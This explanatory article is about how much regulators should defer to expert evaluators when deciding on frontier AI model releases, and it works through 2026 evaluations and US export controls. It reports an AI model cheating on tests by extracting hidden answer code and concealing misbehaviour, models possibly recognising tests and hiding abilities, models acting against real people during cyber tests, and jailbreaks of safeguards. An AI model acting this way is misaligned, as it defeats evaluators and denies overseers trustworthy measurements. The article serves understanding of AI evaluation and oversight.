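# Deference to expert evaluators in regulatory decisions on frontier AI model releases

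## Who evaluates frontier AI models and who decides on their release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and release them, either to the public or at first to a few trusted partners. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies that test the models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. A finding is what such a body reports about a model's capabilities, safeguards or risk. It is separate from a release decision, which allows, delays, restricts or blocks access to the model outside the company that made it.

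The officials who decide on releases can seldom check an evaluator's finding themselves. They can read the test report but cannot rerun the test, and many could not tell a good test from a poor one. An official defers to evaluators when, because of who made a finding, the official gives it more weight than they could justify by checking it alone. An official departs from a finding by deciding against it, either by releasing a model that the evaluators flagged or by blocking one that they cleared.

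### Three roles

The developer trains the model and controls access to it. The evaluator, a public or private technical body, tests the model or its safeguards and reports the result. The decision-maker is the official, agency or court with the legal power to allow or block a release.

In the US and Britain, a developer may release a frontier AI model unless an official finds a legal ground to stop it. A new medicine, by contrast, may not be sold in the US until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. AI developers therefore usually decide for themselves whether to release a model, often based on their own tests. Developers told a committee of British MPs this year that they would not release unsafe models. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that the evidence showed companies apply different safety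 thresholds and themselves judge whether their systems meet them.

When the US government has intervened, it has used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed separating evaluation from decision-making by statute. It argued that a government answerable to Parliament must decide how much risk is acceptable. The government's testing institute would supply the evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits, with power to delay or prohibit a deployment. This divides the decision-maker's job into setting the limit and applying it. An evaluator can help a good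 deal with applying the limit but much less with setting it.

### The bodies that evaluate

None of the main evaluating bodies can block a release on its own authority.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US Commerce Department's body for testing frontier models. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website still uses both names. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, but no power over releases. In May 2026 NIST announced, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft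 and xAI had signed agreements with the centre. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so this added the last of the major US developers. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

CAISI's lack of authority is deliberate. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who created CAISI out of the earlier AI Safety Institute, said of model checks in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted by ETCentric in *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The AI policy news outlet Transformer observed in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to listen to the centre.

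The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), it helps run a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and its Director determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing, so the NSA cannot use it to stop a release.

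The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. It had examined more than 30 models at the time of a government answer reproduced under *Artificial Intelligence* on Parallel Parliament, a website of parliamentary records. It can neither block a release nor require a developer to show it a model. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked the leading developers this autumn to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days.

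The EU's scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the European Commission selects under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and can send it a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Commission, not the panel, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

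Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be private bodies licensed by the government to assess AI developers or their models. They appear in US legislative proposals, one of which would require large developers to hire an IVO but, as Transformer points out, not to follow its recommendations. Private evaluators already work without a licence. Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory for frontier developers, while California and New York, by CSIS's reading, only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Where no law requires their work, private evaluators depend on the large developers, which "can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations", according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

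### Four strengths of deference

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator reports that a model called Heron can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and write working attacks on them, with little help from a skilled person. Heron's developer answers that its filters will block such requests. A minister with the legal power to prohibit Heron's release is inclined to allow it. Her options depend on how strongly the law binds her to the evaluator's finding.

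If deference is advisory, the minister may ignore the evaluators' findings. A prudent minister will read their report first, but she can approve Heron right afterward without having to explain why. The findings of CAISI and UK AISI carry at most this much weight today.

Under an explain-or-follow rule, she may still approve Heron, but she must give written reasons for departing from the finding. She might write that the evaluator tested Heron with the filters off, while the public will only use it with the filters on. Her reasons don't have to prove the evaluator wrong, but they give a court, a legislature or a newspaper something to examine. They are also awkward to write if she really approved Heron because the developer called her.

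Under presumptive deference, she has to meet a higher standard. The finding stands unless somebody rebuts it, and an argument about filters is not enough without evidence, such as a second round of tests in which skilled attackers tried and failed to get past the filters. If the evidence is evenly balanced, Heron stays blocked, whereas under an explain-or-follow rule she would have been free to release it.

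Under binding deference, the minister signs the decision but must follow the evaluator's finding, so the evaluator effectively decides whether Heron is released. The developer can ask for a retest or complain about the evaluator's procedure, but nobody may weigh Heron's benefits against its dangers.

A legislature can vary the strength of deference by purpose. It could make a warning presumptive and a clearance advisory, on the view that releasing a dangerous model does more harm than holding back a safe one. Even strong deference does not guarantee that an evaluator's finding will affect a model's release. Under the US order, the NSA Director's determination settles whether a model is "covered", but the developer of a covered model may still release it when it likes.

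### Reasons to defer, and reasons not to

The main reason for officials to defer to expert evaluators is that the evaluators know more about the models. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. UK AISI found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic later listed in the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. A minister's private office would not have found them. Evaluators have also often had confidential access to a model before any university that a minister might ask for a second opinion has seen it. The US order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, which is too little time to build a testing team from scratch.

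Deference can also protect a decision from lobbying. Transformer describes the June decision on Mythos and Fable as the outcome of a contest among people the president listened to, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. An official who must follow an evaluator's finding, or answer it in writing, can tell a lobbyist that she is not free to ignore it.

The case against deferring to expert evaluators starts from accountability, because voters can remove a minister but not a laboratory's head of testing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gives this reason for leaving decisions about acceptable risk to government. It is a good reason, provided that the public can see what the government is doing. In the US, the public often cannot. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not released it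 when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press. It still publishes some material, and NIST's list of its publications shows new guidance on handling incidents and an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August. But when a finding stays secret, nobody outside government can tell whether the decision-maker followed it.

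Much of a release decision is also not technical. Heron would presumably help the defenders of computer networks as well as their attackers. An expert in malicious software has no special standing to judge whether helping the defenders is worth some chance of a blackout. A finding that includes this judgment without saying so deserves less deference than one that reports only what the model did in the test.

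Another risk is capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve those it should be checking or those who pay for it. An institute that can examine models only with developers' consent has a motive to stay on good terms with them. Pressure can also come from government. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and critics fear that findings will be softened to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a body can gain influence while losing independence.

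Finally, evaluators make mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older testing methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious error along the way. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that when testing is voluntary, major developers may decline to take part, or a review may be too short to identify the risks. A model may therefore go unflagged because nobody has tested it properly.

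### How a layperson can judge an expert

A person who needs an expert lacks the knowledge to tell whether the expert is any good, an old problem that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman took up in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a question the novice cannot settle. Only a specialist can judge whether the experts' key statements, which Goldman called "esoteric", are true, so the novice must rely on indirect evidence. Goldman listed five kinds: how each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, what people qualified to appraise expertise think of them (including their credentials), what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

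Heron's minister is in the novice's position, faced with a disagreement between the evaluator and the developer's own safety team. Although she cannot follow the attack code, she can notice that the developer's team keeps leaving the evaluator's main objection unanswered. Goldman cautioned, however, that a smooth performance may show only skill in debate. She can also see that the developer has a commercial interest in the model's release.

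The number of evaluators who agree can be a misleading guide to whether they are right. Goldman argued that a further expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have gone along with the first one whether or not the claim was true. This matters in AI testing because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the open-source testing software that UK AISI built. Two bodies that run the same tests on the same software can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two bodies with separate methods.

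Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. Findings about AI models can seldom be checked this way. If the minister blocks Heron, nobody learns whether it would have shut down a power station. If she releases it and nothing happens, the filters may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

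If a regulator is satisfied that the evaluator is the better judge, she should set her own opinion aside, according to the view Linda Zagzebski defends in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Zagzebski adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She argues that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for and against believing it, rather than being weighed alongside them.

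A hypothetical example shows the appeal of deference. Suppose an evaluator answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about danger correctly, a minister answers 70 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in a hundred, and the evaluator will be right on 27 of those. If the minister overrules the evaluator whenever they disagree, the accuracy of her decisions falls from 90 per cent to 70. She does best to follow the evaluator every time, even when she feels sure.

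Jennifer Lackey rejects the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) she treats the expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence, often very strong evidence, that a person weighs with everything else. Her main objection is that someone who has put aside all her own reasons cannot notice when an expert makes an outrageous error. Zagzebski can reply that a person must keep judging conscientiously whether the authority deserves trust, and that an outrageous claim may end that trust. But to recognise the claim as outrageous, the person has to use some of the reasons that the authority's view had supposedly replaced. Lackey's argument seems stronger on this point.

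The calculation can also favour a minister who weighs the evaluator's flag against her other evidence. Suppose she starts with even odds that Heron endangers the grid, and the flag favours danger by nine to one. She also holds a confidential report, which the evaluator never saw, that the grid's operators have replaced the software in question, and this favours safety by nineteen to one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they favour safety by nineteen to nine, a probability of about 68 per cent. A minister who had let the flag replace her other reasons would still put the probability of danger at 90 per cent. The advantage comes entirely from the report, which contained information the evaluator lacked. A hunch or a briefing from the developer's lobbyist would not have provided it.

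Zagzebski's view suggests that a regulator should give evaluators presumptive or binding deference on technical questions. The regulator would focus on choosing a trustworthy evaluator and then accept its findings. Lackey's view better fits an explain-or-follow or advisory rule. It requires the evaluator to give its reasons and doubts as well as its verdict, because the regulator cannot weigh the verdict against other evidence without them.

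In practice, politicians mix the two approaches. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told MPs that UK AISI had concluded that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. He included the institute's caveat that this remained "highly uncertain", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He thus adopted the institute's belief along with its doubt, as Zagzebski would recommend. He also pointed to evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which is closer to Lackey's approach.

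Both philosophers are writing about what to believe, but an official deciding on a release has to choose what to do. A minister who fully accepts that Heron can attack power stations still has to decide whether its benefits justify the danger, and the evaluator is not an authority on that question. At its strongest, Zagzebski's argument could support a rule that makes findings about capability binding, but not one that lets the evaluator veto the release.

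## What evaluators measure and what they leave to judgement

A law that made capability findings binding would need some way to separate them from the rest of an evaluator's report. This is hard because evaluators also decide what to measure, how much effort to put into testing and what the results imply. Some of those decisions are about how much risk people should accept.

### One evaluation from start to finish

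In June 2026 METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR works from threat scenarios, which are accounts of how a model could cause serious harm. The most important scenario here was that a model could do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of its successors. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called this one of two precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover. Nobody has seen such a takeover, so the scenario rests on expert judgement. Picking it is also a choice about which risks to test for, because staff who are testing a model's skill at AI research aren't testing whether it can help to make a virus. A government can reasonably tell its evaluators which harms worry it most.

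OpenAI decided what METR could see, and METR (2026) lists what it was given: the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), a set-up guide for outside testers and some answers to a questionnaire about risk. An official can read such a list, and ask what the developer left out, without technical training.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. METR gave Sol its tasks through a harness, a program that passes instructions to a model and carries out the commands it sends back. Deciding how much effort is enough takes judgement that comes with practice. A tester who stops too early will underrate the model, and someone who reads only the results can rarely tell.

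The test runs come closest to pure measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR set more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and recorded how consistently Sol finished each one. From these records it calculated a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes, if the job resembles those in the test.

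METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

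Suppose a law blocked every model with a time horizon above 50 hours. A regulator who had only METR's standard figure would confidently clear Sol, since the whole interval lies below the limit. But under either of the other scoring methods, Sol's estimate is above the limit. The interval leaves out uncertainty about how to treat cheating, which matters more here than chance. There is also no single right way to treat cheating. A model that steals the answers is no use to an employer who wants working software, but a model that can break into the testers' files has shown a skill that an attacker would want.

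METR also assessed whether Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Without a reliable time horizon, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the threshold. These were informed judgements, though OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores. The company had also set the threshold, which was a choice about acceptable risk.

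METR based its conclusion about risk on more than the test. It knew that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, partly from incidents that OpenAI had reported to it. METR took these reports as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's safety practices, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. This is reasonable, but another expert could conclude from the same incidents that OpenAI should not release the model.

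Well-informed people can also disagree about whether a developer has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that internal measures did not show AI doubling the company's pace of development for a sustained period. About six weeks later, METR staff who had spent months investigating Anthropic with deep access reported that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The investigation may have covered newer models than the system card did, and Anthropic redacted some key findings, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

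Heron's minister should defer most to an evaluator's count of what a model did in a given number of runs. She can't improve on that count, and if she doubts it she can ask for the logs or order a repeat. Presumptive deference suits it, and perhaps binding deference, as long as she applies the count only to the conditions of the test. The evaluator's judgement about elicitation, scoring and what the results imply also deserves weight, but another competent evaluator might judge differently. The minister therefore needs to see the reasons, and an explain-or-follow rule fits better. An evaluator can tell her which models a threshold of 50 hours would let through, but she should decide whether to let them through, rather than leave that to the evaluator or the developer.

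### Two correct scores for one model

The choice of harness can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers tested GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that followed Sol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

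The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness.

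Both scores are correct, but comparing results from different harnesses is misleading. When OpenAI launched Astra, it cited the 99.9% and announced that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's, still a huge improvement, but the mismatched figures made it look like nearly thirteen times. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed.

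A regulator who receives a score for hacking or biology has the same problem as with ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3 isn't a test for danger. She needs scores from the same harness to learn whether a new model is a leap beyond the last one. To learn what customers could do with the model after release, she needs a score from the harness that most resembles the product they will get, which may be the higher score. She can't use a single percentage for either purpose if the harness isn't named.

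### What ten runs can show

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

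Ten runs are too few to establish that the model's success rate doubled in a month, because a model with a fixed true success rate could finish a different number of runs each time the institute repeated the test. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval accounts for this variation. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate at which a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval is about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10, it is about 26% to 88%.

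The intervals overlap widely. If the two versions had equal ability and finished 9 of their 20 runs between them, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs therefore doesn't establish by itself that the newer version was better. It probably was, because it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had not.

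The same reasoning applies when a model never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, it will fail ten independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. A model that gets into the network one time in four could therefore plausibly fail all ten runs by chance, and the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%. To bring that bound under 1%, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row.

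Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If the true rate were 7%, the bottom of the April interval, an attacker who could make ten attempts undetected would have about an even chance of getting in at least once.

One success can be enough to show that an attack is possible. CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on The Last Ones, and it finished in 1 of 10 attempts. The exact confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to about 45%, so the test gives little information about how often it would succeed. CAISI nonetheless concluded, in an evaluation on NIST's website, that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. That conclusion is sound because the model did so once in the test.

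### From a simulated network to a real one

Confidence intervals account only for chance, so an evaluator who records many successes must still judge what they imply outside the test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished 11. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give an exact confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so luck can't explain the result.

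Real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that could matter more than luck. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats, including the absence of any security team to respond to the attack. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models could do in these conditions, since a larger budget or a skilled human helper could get more out of them, but it would be misleading about the danger to real companies, which may have defenders watching.

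Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned against reading UK AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. UK AISI had counted successful runs, and Haigh added the NCSC's knowledge of those practices. A minister should take his judgement seriously, but she can ask what share he has in mind and what he bases it on.

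Forecasts deserve more caution. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try. One missed forecast is a short track record, but Goldman's novice can use this kind of evidence. The five hours in Engadget's headline can also mislead, because that was the model's fastest run and its median run took about 15 hours.

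### When a model fails a test

A model's failure to show a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, partly because the testers may not have tried hard enough. In its tests of individual hacking skills, UK AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt.

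OpenAI had a similar experience with ARC-AGI-3. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff were puzzled by Sol's low scores and turned on the two features that the Provider Adapter harness later used for Astra, which tripled the scores. OpenAI had good reason to look for those settings because a high score on a puzzle benchmark is good publicity, but a developer has less reason to look when a high score for hacking could delay a release.

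Safety precautions can also limit elicitation. UK AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls after models used that access to act against real people in a small number of runs. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which was prudent, but a model that failed under those conditions might have succeeded with access.

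Evaluators often have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, tested its capabilities on five tasks, and called the work preliminary. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate improvements over an earlier Anthropic model and thought it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI research. Such a short evaluation could hardly support a firmer conclusion.

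A model's failure on a test can also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking such systems, since it had got stuck in the office part of the network. By May, the newer version had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who treated the April failure as a clearance for Mythos Preview in general would have been wrong within weeks.

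A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave better than it would in ordinary use or hide an ability. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't show that Sol held anything back, and METR did not claim that it did. But METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. It added that evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

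The problem seems to be getting worse. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Sol failed on Zero Energy, the range that both Astra models solved. This is good evidence that Sol is a weaker attacker than they are, but much poorer evidence that it is safe to release. The difference supports giving evaluators' warnings presumptive weight and treating their clearances as only advisory, at least until evaluators get more time and deeper access.

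### What a finding must state to be usable

UK AISI gives a good example of a careful finding when it explains one of its time horizons. It states the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5), the token limit per task (2.5 million), the success rate (80%) and the task length (16 minutes for a human expert). It adds that the estimate holds only for tasks similar to those in its own set. An official can tell from these details when the estimate applies.

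The evaluator should also state which version of the model it tested and whether the developer plans to release that version. Epoch AI, a research group, found that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at tests of an early version. The model's first outside users received the much stronger April version.

The description of access should cover safeguards. UK AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, so its findings cover what the models can do but not what the public can get them to do. Evidence about the safeguards has to come from other tests. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and Sol 59%, in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's safeguards. A decision-maker needs both kinds of finding, and would do well to ask who chose the test requests.

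The evaluator should describe its effort by giving the harness, the token limit, the number of runs and the days of access. It should describe uncertainty by giving the raw counts, an interval, and any other result that a defensible scoring rule would have produced, as METR did for Sol. It should also list what it did not test. METR stated in its summary on Opus 5.5 that it had not assessed the model's alignment (whether its goals and behaviour match what its developer intends) or verified compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

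A usable finding on Heron might read as follows. The evaluator tested the version intended for release for 15 working days, with its filters off and without internet access. The model wrote a working attack on power-station software in 4 of 20 runs (95% interval about 6% to 44%), using up to 100 million tokens per run. The evaluator did not test the filters, or try the attacks against a network with a security team on duty. From this, the minister would know that Heron can write such attacks, and that the finding is no evidence for the developer's claim that its filters will stop them.

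## How the US government used evaluators in its 2026 release decisions

In June 2026 the US government twice held back frontier models. It blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable with export controls on 12 June, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It did not publish a finding as detailed as the one on Heron in either case. Most of what outsiders know about the tests behind these decisions comes from the companies or from anonymous officials. Their accounts suggest that evaluators had little influence on the decision to block the Anthropic models and rather more on the decision to allow them back.

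### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, ten days before the first of these decisions. Section 3 covers the release of frontier models. Trump assigned the work, with a 60-day deadline, to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Director of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency). They also had to consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST).

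Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process (secret tests of how well AI models can hack) and to fix the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether he determines the threshold itself or only which models are above it. Either way, he need not consult NIST, whose director Trump named only among the people to consult when designing the scheme. He may still ask CAISI, which is part of NIST, for its view of a model.

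The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. Section 3 does not require developers to delay a public launch until the testers have finished or are satisfied.

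The order contains no procedure for resolving disagreements. A developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no right to a retest or an appeal, and under section 5 nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court. The NSA Director must consult the Director of CISA but need not follow, answer or record his advice. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that, because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal standards. The Congressional Research Service said the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as benchmarking.

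These gaps matter because a determination could have consequences, even though it formally has none. Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models, but that clause limits only section 3. In section 5, Trump left intact the powers that other laws give to government departments, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

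### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in hacking, went to the public. Anthropic described the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an evaluator's main question about Fable was whether its safeguards would hold.

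Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, Transformer reported. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object.

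The finding that led to the ban came from a private company, Amazon, whose researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. Fortune (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. At least five other companies also called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

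Amazon's warning deserved attention because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product. But Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon's report could show that a bypass worked, but someone still had to judge how much danger the bypass added.

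The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials say they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico. Trump adviser David Sacks said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and cited a national security threat without explaining it. In both accounts, only about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the formal order.

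That order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US officials treat giving a foreigner access to a model as an export even if the foreigner is in the US, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities and took both models offline for everyone that night. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

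Anthropic said the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but Axios did not report their date or results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government evaluator had confirmed Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter.

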